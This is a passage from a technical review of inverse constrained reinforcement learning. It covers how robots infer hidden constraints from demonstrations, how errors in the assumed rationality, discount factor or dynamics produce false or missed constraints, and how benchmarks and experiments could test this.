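1. ∇f(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0. The limit exactly balances any remaining pull toward a lower cost.
2. g(x) ≤ 0. The demonstrator respects the limit.
3. λ ≥ 0. The limit can only hold the demonstrator back.
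4. λg(x) = 0. A limit that the demonstrator doesn't touch has no effect.

Suppose a cart on a track has a cost of (x − 5)², so the ideal position is 5 meters, but the operator stops it at 3. The learner suspects a limit of the form x ≤ d. At x = 3 the slope of the cost is −4, so the first condition requires λ = 4. The fourth condition then requires d = 3, so one demonstration locates the limit. If the cart had stopped at 5, λ would be zero, and the limit could be anywhere from 5 meters onward or not exist. The method can therefore locate a constraint only when the constraint keeps the demonstrator from reaching a lower cost.

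If the demonstrator is imperfect, there may be no limit that satisfies all the conditions. The learner then minimizes the *residual*, the amount by which the conditions fail. Suppose a second recording shows the cart at 3.2 meters. The limit must be at least 3.2, so the first stop was at least 0.2 meters short of it. With d = 3.2 and the best choice of λ, the squared errors in the first and fourth conditions add up to 0.62. If the learner treated the first stop as unrelated to a limit, the total would be 16. The learner therefore puts the limit at 3.2 and attributes the first stop to slight carelessness by the demonstrator, since under this method small mistakes lead to small errors in the limit.

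But a small residual doesn't show that a limit exists. If the track is clear and the operator likes to stop at 3 meters, a limit at 3 meters satisfies every condition exactly. As with the gate, the false constraint makes the model look accurate.

Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, apply this idea to limits with straight or flat boundaries. They assume known linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. If the learner knows how many limits there are and which demonstrated points touch each one, enough such points determine the boundaries exactly, just as two points determine a line. Otherwise, the learner alternates between finding the best multipliers for the current boundary and the best boundary for the current multipliers. Each step is a simple least-squares problem, but the process can settle on a suboptimal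 solution.

If the number of constraints is unknown, the learner adds them one at a time until adding another barely reduces the residual. With the suggested settings it always adds at least one, so it would return a false constraint in an environment with no hidden constraints. Papadimitriou and Li note that designers can change this by choosing a different starting value.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to stay on one side of each of two planes. The arm didn't move exactly as the linear equations predicted, so its trajectories weren't quite optimal. The method still recovered the constraints well, even from a single demonstration. This is evidence that it tolerates small, unsystematic errors. The test didn't include a systematic bias, such as keeping a comfortable distance from every wall, which would move the inferred constraints away from the real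 ones. The researchers also chose starting positions that brought the arm into enough contact with the constraints, and they warn that inference can be inaccurate without it.

### Inventing better trajectories

The KKT conditions give little information about places the demonstrators never went near. To cover those places, some methods generate trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations and label them as constraint violations.

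Guorui Quan, Guiliang Liu and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024 that works entirely from stored recordings. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the learner has one set of recordings from experts and another from policies that may break the rules. The learner constructs patterns of behavior that earn higher rewards than the experts did and uses them to identify the forbidden region. It can learn from the second set what happens away from the experts' routes, but somebody has to collect that set, possibly by breaking the rules.

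Zhang and colleagues avoid this with Counterfactual KKT, published in October 2026. They train a model of the robot's movements on the expert recordings alone. The learner takes stretches of 24 steps from the recordings and randomly changes the actions in each one 64 times. The model predicts where the original and changed actions lead, and the learner keeps each changed stretch that earns more reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward. It then trains a neural network to classify the kept stretches as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues also analyze how errors in such a movement model affect the inferred constraints.

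A second part of the training applies the KKT conditions to the experts' own steps. It treats each step separately, because the complete conditions, which link every step to the next, caused numerical failures in two environments and very low rewards in the others.

Labeling trajectories with higher reward than the demonstration as forbidden goes wrong if the demonstrator misses permitted reward, as the myopic one did at the gate. For example, if a walker wanders along an open pavement while reading her phone, the learner treats a straighter path as a violation. Chou and colleagues could allow for her wandering by setting δ above zero, but Counterfactual KKT keeps any stretch with a positive gain, however small. Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter rule that kept only the quarter of stretches with the largest gains, but it led to more violations in all five of their robot tasks. Those tasks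 used recordings from trained experts, so the result doesn't show which rule would work better with careless demonstrators.

With these experts, the labels were mostly right. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the kept stretches contained a real violation. But when a stretch contains a violation anywhere, the learner treats the whole stretch as forbidden on average, and in one task a quarter of the individual states were permitted. In HalfCheetah, where the rule bans a region behind the starting point, no kept stretch broke the rule on its first step, but 83% had broken it by the last.

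The table shows what share of a separate set of recorded steps each constraint allowed and how often a policy trained with the inferred constraint broke the real one.

| Task | Steps truly permitted | Allowed by the KKT part alone | Allowed by the full method | Violations per 1,000 steps, Quan and colleagues | Violations per 1,000 steps, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 77% | 99% | 68% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
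| Ant with a joint limit | 63% | 89% | 53% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper with a joint limit | 45% | 59% | 24% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah with a blocked region | 51% | 39% | 36% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 26% | 69% | 20% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The invented trajectories alone produced a constraint that rejected every step in all five tasks. The KKT part alone usually allowed too much. Combining them gave a more accurate constraint, but it was still too strict every time. In the Hopper task, 45% of all steps were permitted but the combined constraint allowed only 24%, so it must have rejected at least 47% of the permitted steps. False constraints may therefore account for some of the reduction in violations compared with Quan and colleagues' method.

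Zhang and colleagues, who developed Counterfactual KKT, compared it with Quan and colleagues' older method in four simulated mazes. They measured the overlap between the true and inferred forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT scored 0.71 on average, and the older method scored 0.43. In another of their tests, the learner had to locate a wall at −3. The older method put it at −1.23 for HalfCheetah, which forbids permitted space, and at −3.99 for Ant, which permits forbidden space.

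### Demonstrators who may not be optimal at all

The weakest useful assumption is that the demonstrators obeyed the constraints. A learner can then conclude nothing from the routes the demonstrators didn't take, but it can still work out that some new behavior is safe.

Mixing demonstrated policies works well for soft constraints that limit an average total cost. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy's expected cost is linear in how often it visits each state-action pair. A robot that chooses at random between two demonstrated policies at the start of each trip therefore has an average cost between theirs. If both policies stay within the limit, the mixture does too, so the learner doesn't need to know the limit.

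The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. If each demonstration is a point on a graph, with one axis for each feature that might carry a cost, the hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. David Lindner and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a learner treat only this set as safe. Papadimitriou and Brown describe the method as building safe sets from experts who act under different reward functions. The learner doesn't need to know those rewards.

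Suppose three demonstrated policies have average energy use and noise of (2, 6), (6, 2) and (5, 5). The point (4, 4) is halfway between the first two, so it is safe. The learner avoids (2, 2), despite its low energy use and noise, because it is outside the triangle formed by the demonstrations (their convex hull). The demonstrations are compatible with a rule that the two numbers must add up to at least 8, which might exist because a delivery robot has to move fast enough and be loud enough for people to notice it. For any point outside the hull, some linear rule allows all the demonstrations and forbids that point, so no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. Designers who know that less energy and less noise can never break a rule could add that assumption, and the learner would then accept (2, 2).

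The drawback is that the robot can do little that is new. No mixture of walks around the courtyard crosses it, no matter how many walks the learner sees or how much time crossing would save. If all the recordings end at the west door, the hull contains no route to the north door. The hull also needs varied demonstrations. With ten features, it has no volume until there are at least eleven demonstrations. Optimal demonstrators help, although safety doesn't depend on them. If rewards are linear in the features, optimal demonstrators with different goals push toward different edges of the permitted set, so the hull of their behavior gradually fills it.

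Joining pieces of different policies can break an average limit that mixing whole policies would respect. Suppose trips may use 10 units of energy on average. One demonstrator uses 8 units before the fountain and 2 after it, and another uses 2 before and 8 after. A robot that copies the first demonstrator up to the fountain and the second after it uses 16. For a hard constraint on states and actions, joining is safe because every demonstrated step was permitted, so a learner can allow any route made entirely of those steps.

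A demonstrator who breaks the rule can still mislead the learner, because the hull will then contain forbidden behavior. Estimating average costs from only a few trips can also mislead it. The method never infers prohibitions, so a bad noise model can't lead it to infer one, but the robot still has to treat everything outside the hull as off limits.

### Demonstrators with different goals

Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, published by Shah and colleagues in May 2026, keeps a noise model but drops the assumption that all demonstrators want the same thing. The learner must be given the number of types of demonstrator, but not who belongs to which type or what each type prefers. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, fits a separate set of preferences to each type, adds the constraints that best explain all the demonstrators' behavior, and repeats these steps.

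In the example of the café and the library, a learner that models the two groups separately and correctly no longer predicts that most people will take the middle path. It predicts so few that, with a threshold of 0.1, it doesn't infer that the path is forbidden when nobody takes it.

Each type still follows the maximum-entropy model, so a bias that all the demonstrators share remains a problem. Learning preferences from the same recordings also makes it hard again to tell dislike from prohibition. In the test where water was forbidden, the learner inferred the rule but also gave water a negative value for both types of expert. If it had inferred a strong enough dislike, it would have predicted that nobody would enter the water even without a rule, and there would have been no reason to infer one.

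Across 50 simulated data sets, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden squares on average, and 13% of the squares it banned were actually permitted. It doesn't handle soft constraints. Shah and colleagues also warn that using the wrong number of types can force different kinds of behavior into one distorted set of preferences.

### Demonstrations that somebody has ranked

More information can also reduce how much the learner has to assume about demonstrators. The ranked groups in Papadimitriou and Brown's method can include very bad trajectories, because the learner no longer interprets a trajectory as an attempt to do well. It interprets the ranking instead. The probability that a person ranks trajectory i above trajectory j is

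P(i above j) = exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ)),

where R is the average reward per step, including any penalty for breaking a constraint. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two trajectories, so the noise model now describes the judge instead of the demonstrator.

Under this formula, the order of the trajectories alone gives little information about whether a violation is bad or catastrophic. At β = 1, a judge ranks the better trajectory higher 99.3% of the time if the difference is 5, and practically always if it is 50. Papadimitriou and Brown let the user also specify the relative sizes of the gaps between groups, for example that the gap between the second and third is about four times the gap between the first and second. In a navigation task with one mild and one severe penalty, this made the estimated penalties considerably more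 accurate.

They also compared their method with the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues. Simulated robots were penalized for going beyond a hidden line at 8 for HalfCheetah and at 10 for Ant.

| Robot | Mean squared error, Gaurav and colleagues | Mean squared error, ranked groups |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 69.74 | 0.073 |
| Ant | 103.37 | 0.20 |

The square roots of these errors are about 8.4 and 10.2 for the older method, and 0.3 and 0.4 for the new one. The older method tended to put the line near the robots' starting positions, which ruled out almost all the permitted space ahead of them. It had 200 good demonstrations, some of which crossed the line, while the new method had 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, labeled as good or bad. The comparison therefore shows the value of labeled violations more than which algorithm is better.

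Someone who puts slow trajectories in the bad group because they are boring could still lead the learner to infer a false constraint if slow robots happen to spend more time in some permitted area. The experiments didn't test such mistakes. The robots' groups came from simulation, and in the tests with several levels of severity, the researchers adjusted the gaps between groups to match the true rewards.

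## Do results about rewards hold for constraints?

The theorems of Skalse and Abate, like those of Hong and colleagues, are about learners that can infer any reward that fits the demonstrations. A constraint learner usually takes the reward as known and infers only the constraints, so neither set of theorems automatically applies to it. How much carries over depends largely on whether the learner infers penalties or outright bans.

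### When constraint inference becomes reward inference

Many methods treat a constraint as something with a price. The learner looks for a cost function c(s, a) and a multiplier λ, the price of one unit of cost, and trains a policy to maximize r − λc. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

max over c, max over λ, min over π of [J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)],

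where J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. The learner thus picks the costs that make the expert look best compared with the strongest rival policy.

They prove that λ is unnecessary if the learner may multiply any cost function by any positive number, because doubling λ has the same effect as doubling the cost function. They also prove that if rewards and costs are both weighted sums of the same features, with weights of either sign, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning applied to the total r − c solves the constraint problem too.

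The theorem doesn't apply to bans, so it doesn't cover Scobee and Sastry's algorithm or Anwar and colleagues' network. A square is either forbidden or not, so a ban can't be doubled, and a classifier whose output must lie between 0 and 1 can't double it either.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler approach on five simulated robots. Even their basic version broke the rules less often than the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method. A version with several modifications also earned significantly more reward. The most useful modification was a term that pushes the cost of states the expert visited toward zero. But the researchers also trained the policies with a different algorithm, and they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't prove the simpler approach is always better. The comparison also doesn't test the noise model, since both approaches assume maximum entropy.

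Hugessen and colleagues don't analyze what happens when β or the discount factor is wrong. But their theorem implies that, in the cases it covers, the theorems about rewards apply to the total r − c, because that total is as unrestricted as any inferred reward. They don't apply to c alone, the part a designer would call the constraint.

### A wrong β distorts the penalty

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for every reward that fits a maximum causal entropy demonstrator when nothing is forbidden:

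r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + potential shaping.

A wrong β only rescales this reward, apart from the shaping. Now fix r at the nominal reward and let the learner infer a penalty c instead. Rearranging the formula gives

c(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a | s) + potential shaping.

The rest of the argument is a calculation from this formula, not a result in their paper. Suppose walkers make a single choice among open routes, and their true β is β\*. Then log π equals β\*r minus a constant, and the learner infers

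c = (1 − β\*/β) r + a constant.

If β is right, the penalty is the same for every route and has no effect. If β is wrong, the learner infers penalties where there are none. The table shows these penalties for three permitted routes worth 2, 1 and 0, with the constant chosen so that the smallest penalty is zero.

| Walkers' β | Learner's β | Penalty on the route worth 2 | Penalty on the route worth 1 | Penalty on the route worth 0 |
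|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

If the learner's β is too high, the false penalties fall on the better routes, and the penalties on any two routes differ by no more than their rewards do. If β is too low, the false penalties fall on the worse routes and can be any size.

These errors are harmless while the robot keeps the same task, because the total r − c is still a rescaled version of r and so ranks the routes correctly, as the reward theorems imply. They can cause mistakes when the same penalty is used with a different reward. Suppose the robot in the last row has to deliver a parcel worth 10 at the end of the worst route. That route is now the best of the three, but the robot values it at 0 + 10 − 18 = −8 and stays on its usual route, worth 2.

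A wrong β can also hide a real rule. In an example of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's, one action is worth 2 more than another, and a soft constraint limits it to 75% of choices. The numbers fit the courtyard, where crossing saves 20 seconds. With β = 1, 88% of walkers would cross if they were free to, but under the limit 75% do. A learner that knows the reward infers a penalty of 2 − (ln 3)/β:

| Learner's β | Inferred penalty on crossing |
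|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.45 |

At β = 0.55, the learner concludes that there is no rule and that the walkers are a little careless. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the example for the opposite case, in which the learner knows the limit and has to infer the reward. While the limit is holding people back, 75% of them cross for any advantage of at least 1.10, so the learner can't tell how much they want to cross.

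A wrong β can also lead to inferring bans that don't exist or missing ones that do, as in the earlier examples. The cause is again that the nominal reward is fixed, so the error can only affect the inferred constraints.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

The worst-case results for errors in the discount factor don't carry over to constraints so easily. Skalse and Abate show that any error in γ can ruin an inferred reward, but their proof relies on pairs of rewards that differ by something like a refundable deposit. A learner with a fixed reward and a list of possible bans can't represent such a pair, because a ban can remove an option but can't charge people 180 and give them back 200.

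Their other main assumption, unlimited data, makes hard constraints easy to infer. If demonstrators take each permitted action at least occasionally and never take a forbidden one, a learner that treats every action it never sees as forbidden will eventually be right, regardless of the β or γ it assumes. It can stay wrong only about places that people can't reach without breaking a rule, such as a shed in the middle of a forbidden courtyard. For hard constraints, a wrong noise model therefore causes errors only while data is limited.

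But data is always limited. In the gate example, a learner that assumed γ = 1 wrongly banned the gate after ten demonstrations by a walker with γ = 0.5. Other values of the walker's γ give a sense of how large the error has to be:

| Walker's γ | Share of trips through the gate | Chance that ten trips all avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 1 in 3 million |
| 0.8 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 17% |
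| 0.6 | 5.7% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 80% |

In every row, the learner predicts that 95% of trips will use the gate, so it bans the gate whenever all ten trips avoid it. The risk of wrongly banning it grows steadily with the error in γ, and a small error does almost no harm. This result looks much closer to Hong and colleagues' view than to Skalse and Abate's.

The reassurance depends on the nominal reward, however. Suppose the known reward includes a deposit. Walkers pay 1,800 to enter the courtyard and get 2,000 back one step later, and crossing is otherwise worth 1 more than going around. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 and β = 1 expects 73% of people to cross. To walkers with γ = 0.89, the refund is worth only 1,780, so crossing leaves them 19 worse off and they practically never do it. An error of 0.01 in γ is enough to make the learner infer a false ban. Because the designers know the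 reward, they can anticipate this problem by recalculating the learner's predictions with a slightly different γ and distrusting any ban that depends on the exact value.

Methods that learn penalties are more vulnerable to errors in γ, because a cost function with negative values can represent a refund. Hugessen and colleagues' practical versions either discourage or forbid negative costs, and the version that forbids them also caps costs at 20. The cap limits the size of any deposit-like pattern, and therefore the effect of a small error in γ.

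Errors about the dynamics work in a similar way. In Skalse and Abate's slippery grid, two rewards produce the same behavior on ice and opposite behavior on dry ground. A known reward removes that ambiguity, but an error about the dynamics can still lead to a false ban. Suppose the courtyard is icy, and crossing saves 20 seconds (worth 2) but carries a 30% chance of a fall, with a penalty of 20. Crossing is then worth 4 less than going around, so at β = 1 only 1.8% of walkers cross. A learner that assumes the ground is dry predicts that 88% will cross, and there is a 70% chance that twenty recordings will lead it to infer a false ban.

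For rewards, a result about dynamics is more encouraging. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove an upper bound on the learner's loss in performance, set by the distance between the expert's dynamics and the learner's. But a learner can lose little performance and still infer a wrong constraint. For example, a robot that wrongly treats the courtyard as off limits may lose only 20 seconds per trip.

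### The optimistic bound covers penalties but not bans

Hong and colleagues' bound should apply to a penalty of unknown size, because a known reward minus an unknown penalty on crossing is a reward with one unknown number, which is the kind of problem they study. If crossing is worth 2 more than going around and carries a penalty of 1, the numbers match those in the earlier example. The model predicts that 73.1% of walkers cross, but 75% do, and the learner's estimate of the penalty is off by 0.10.

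The bound depends on how large a penalty the designers consider possible. If the penalty can't exceed 5, the curvature c is at least 0.045 and the bound on the error is 0.20. If it could be as high as 10, the minimum c falls to 0.0003 and the bound rises to 2.4. Under this model, any finite penalty leaves some chance of crossing, so a ban corresponds to an infinite penalty. The curvature is then zero, and the bound doesn't limit the error.

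For a fixed data set, a slightly better noise model will usually leave the inferred bans unchanged, but will occasionally add or remove a whole banned region. The probability of a mistake can fall gradually as the noise model improves, as in the table of discount factors. A version of Hong and colleagues' theorem for hard constraints would have to bound that probability. It would also have to assume that demonstrators take each permitted option with at least some minimum frequency, since the guarantee would fail for any option they never take.

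### A sensitivity bound for learned dynamics

Zhang and colleagues come closer to such a theorem in an appendix to their 2026 paper. It covers their method for constraints of a known form, such as a wall whose position is unknown. The learner first fits a neural network with weights ψ to the robot's movements, then finds the constraint that best satisfies the KKT conditions. Let z(ψ) be the list of inferred constraint parameters and multipliers. Near a particular set of weights ψ̂, they prove that

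‖z(ψ) − z(ψ̂)‖ ≤ K ‖ψ − ψ̂‖ + terms of order ‖ψ − ψ̂‖².

A small change in the movement model therefore causes at most a proportionate change in the constraint. The constant of proportionality is K = ‖(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂ψ‖, where F(z, ψ) = 0 expresses the optimality conditions. The result requires the matrix ∂F/∂z to be invertible. It also requires *strict complementarity*, which means that every limit either clearly restricts the demonstrator or clearly does not.

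The second requirement looks impossible to meet as written, because the equations contain overlapping conditions, each with its own multiplier. The data determine only a combination of those multipliers, so the matrix has no inverse. Merging the overlapping conditions should repair the proof in simple cases. Even then, the bound covers only errors in the learned dynamics and still requires an optimal expert.

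It also leaves out the case in which false constraints arise. Suppose an operator pushes a cart from position 0 toward position 5 with effort u, and the cart stops at x = u. The total cost is (x − 5)² + (2/3)u². No wall is in the way, but the operator stops at 3 because pushing farther isn't worth the effort. For a learner that overestimates how far each push moves the cart by 10%, the cost of effort doesn't fully explain stopping at 3. The KKT conditions then give a multiplier of 0.36, and the learner infers a wall at exactly 3. With the correct dynamics, the multiplier is zero and the wall could be anywhere beyond 3 or not exist, so the true solution isn't unique and the theorem doesn't apply. A learner that underestimates the effect of a push infers no wall.

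In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested errors in the nominal reward, which a constraint learner also can't correct. They replaced the exact reward with a neural network's approximation. One network learned to predict only the reward's value, while the other also learned its *gradient*, or how the reward changes with small changes in the robot's state and actions. They then trained policies with the resulting constraints and counted violations per 1,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

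| Task | Exact reward | Approximate values only | Approximate values and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant with a joint limit | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper with a joint limit | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah with a blocked region | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

The results varied a lot between runs, but the first approximation did worse than the exact reward on every task. A nominal reward that is roughly right about how good each situation is can therefore still mislead the learner about what is forbidden. The count of violations would mainly reveal missed constraints, and the experiment didn't measure whether a wrong reward also led the learner to infer false ones.

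### Using the constraint somewhere else

Designers usually infer a constraint so that a robot can use it in a new place or for a new task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a strict condition for transferring an inferred reward when the constraints are known. The learner must recover the reward exactly, up to an added constant, to guarantee that it works under slightly different dynamics and any constraint threshold. If the reward could be anything, this is impossible even with a correct behavioral model, because the learner can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It becomes possible if the reward consists of a few features that can't reproduce either shaping or the safety costs, which designers can check when they know the dynamics.

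A constraint learner with the right nominal reward has already met this condition for the reward. It still has to transfer the constraint, and a fixed penalty can fail to transfer even if the learner made no mistake, as in the earlier example of a detour worth 9. In the example with a 75% limit, the correct penalty on crossing was 0.90. If the weather changes and crossing becomes worth 3 more than going around, a robot that keeps the old penalty will cross 89% of the time. If someone removes the limit instead, people will cross 88% of the time, but the robot will still cross 75% of the time.

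Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion in general. They compare learning a reward correction with learning a separate constraint. Learning the correction takes less data, but the correction may not keep the robot safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint instead largely avoids this problem.

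Hugessen and colleagues answer that their method has no disadvantage here, because a robot can treat the learned cost function as a constraint and find a new multiplier λ for the new task. Liu and colleagues object that separating the cost from the total reward requires the right multiplier, which may be as hard to find as learning the constraint directly. This objection seems weak when the reward is known. The learner can subtract the known reward, and the scale of the remaining cost doesn't matter if the limit has the same scale. In the courtyard, walkers who cross 75% of the time at a cost of 0.90 per crossing have an average cost of 0.675. A robot that stays within that average will also cross at most 75% of the time, however attractive crossing becomes.

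However, the conversion makes errors in β more serious, because it can turn a large false penalty into almost a ban. In the earlier example, the walkers had β = 5, and the learner assumed 0.5 and inferred penalties of 0, 9 and 18. The walkers nearly always take the best route, so their average cost under these penalties is only 0.06. A robot that treats this average as a limit can use the worst route on no more than 0.3% of its trips, however large the reward at the end of it.

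The dynamics may also change between training and use. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that such a change can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. "Misspecification" in the title refers to this difference between environments, not to a wrong model of the demonstrator. For example, people may safely walk along the edge of a pond when the ground is dry, so a learner correctly concludes that the edge is permitted. When the ground is icy, a robot that relies on this conclusion may slip into the water.

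The paper's solution is AR-ICRL, an algorithm that trains the robot against an imaginary opponent whose interference represents the effect of wrong dynamics. The learner then adjusts the constraint until the policy matches the demonstrations. This should protect against missed constraints in the new environment. It doesn't obviously protect against false ones, because a robot that prepares for ice has a reason to avoid more places than the demonstrators did.

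### Where the benchmarks get their experts

Experiments could settle how much all of this matters, but the standard ones use experts that suit the learner. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers follow, so recordings of real people can't show whether a learner's answer is right. The researchers instead added known constraints to simulated environments, trained artificial agents to obey them, and by default kept only the trajectories that didn't violate the true constraint.

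These experts aren't guaranteed to be optimal, and the learners outperform them in some easier environments. But the experts pursue exactly the reward that the learner assumes. In the robot tasks, the maximum-entropy learner also trains its own policy with the algorithm that trained the experts. There is no reason to expect these experts to be impatient, have habits, or overlook routes as people do.

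The researchers also placed each constraint where an agent unaware of it would tend to break it. This is sensible for a first benchmark, but it makes the true constraints the easiest kind to find, because demonstrations that never break them would be surprising if the constraints did not exist.

The benchmark's most realistic test uses HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German highways, divided into 3,041 scenes. In each scene, the program controls one car while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The car must reach its destination without exceeding 40 meters per second or, in a second task, without coming within 20 meters of another vehicle. The demonstrations again come from artificial agents trained on the true constraint, not from the recorded drivers.

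| Method | Runs breaking the speed limit | Reward before a violation | Runs breaking the distance limit | Reward before a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of GAIL | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Binary classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Probability distribution over constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The variant of GAIL broke the limits least often but drove very badly. The benchmark paper attributes this to the potentially enormous penalties that the method subtracts from the reward. False constraints might also contribute, but the benchmark's scores don't measure them.

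The benchmark varies the share of demonstrations that break the rule and the amount of random noise in the environment, but not the experts' β or discount factor. Hugessen and colleagues used its environments and expert data, and tested imperfect experts only by including demonstrations that broke the rule. Zhang and colleagues measured whether their inferred constraints were too strict, but used only trained experts.

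### An experiment that could decide the question

A better experiment would vary the demonstrators and keep the learner the same. The environment could be a grid with a known reward, some delayed payoffs, and several permitted routes that demonstrators rarely need. Half the runs would have a hidden constraint and half would not. Some simulated demonstrators would differ from the learner's model by known amounts, with a β between a fifth and five times the assumed value and a γ that was off by 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Others would discount hyperbolically or repeat one route out of habit.

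Four learners would receive the same recordings. The first would infer a reward, the second bans, and the third penalties. The fourth would also infer bans but would be given each demonstrator's true β and γ. Its mistakes would show how many errors come from limited data alone, and any further errors by the second learner would come from the wrong noise model. The researchers would count false and missed constraints separately after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations. They would then close the usual route and measure how well each robot performed.

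Hong and colleagues' optimism would largely carry over to constraints if false constraints became more common only gradually as the noise model got worse, and disappeared with more data. But if errors no larger than the usual uncertainty about people's patience were enough to produce many false constraints, designers would have good reason to be pessimistic, even though Skalse and Abate's theorems don't cover this case.

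The same design would work with people. Scobee and Sastry had 16 volunteers walk around a real obstacle. A new study could recruit a larger group and pay them small amounts, some after a delay, for reaching goals on a screen. Researchers would tell half the participants to stay out of a certain area and give the others no rule. The payments would fix the nominal reward, at least approximately, and the researchers would know the true constraint because they had set it. The participants with no rule would provide the clearest evidence, since any constraint the learner inferred from their behavior would be false.
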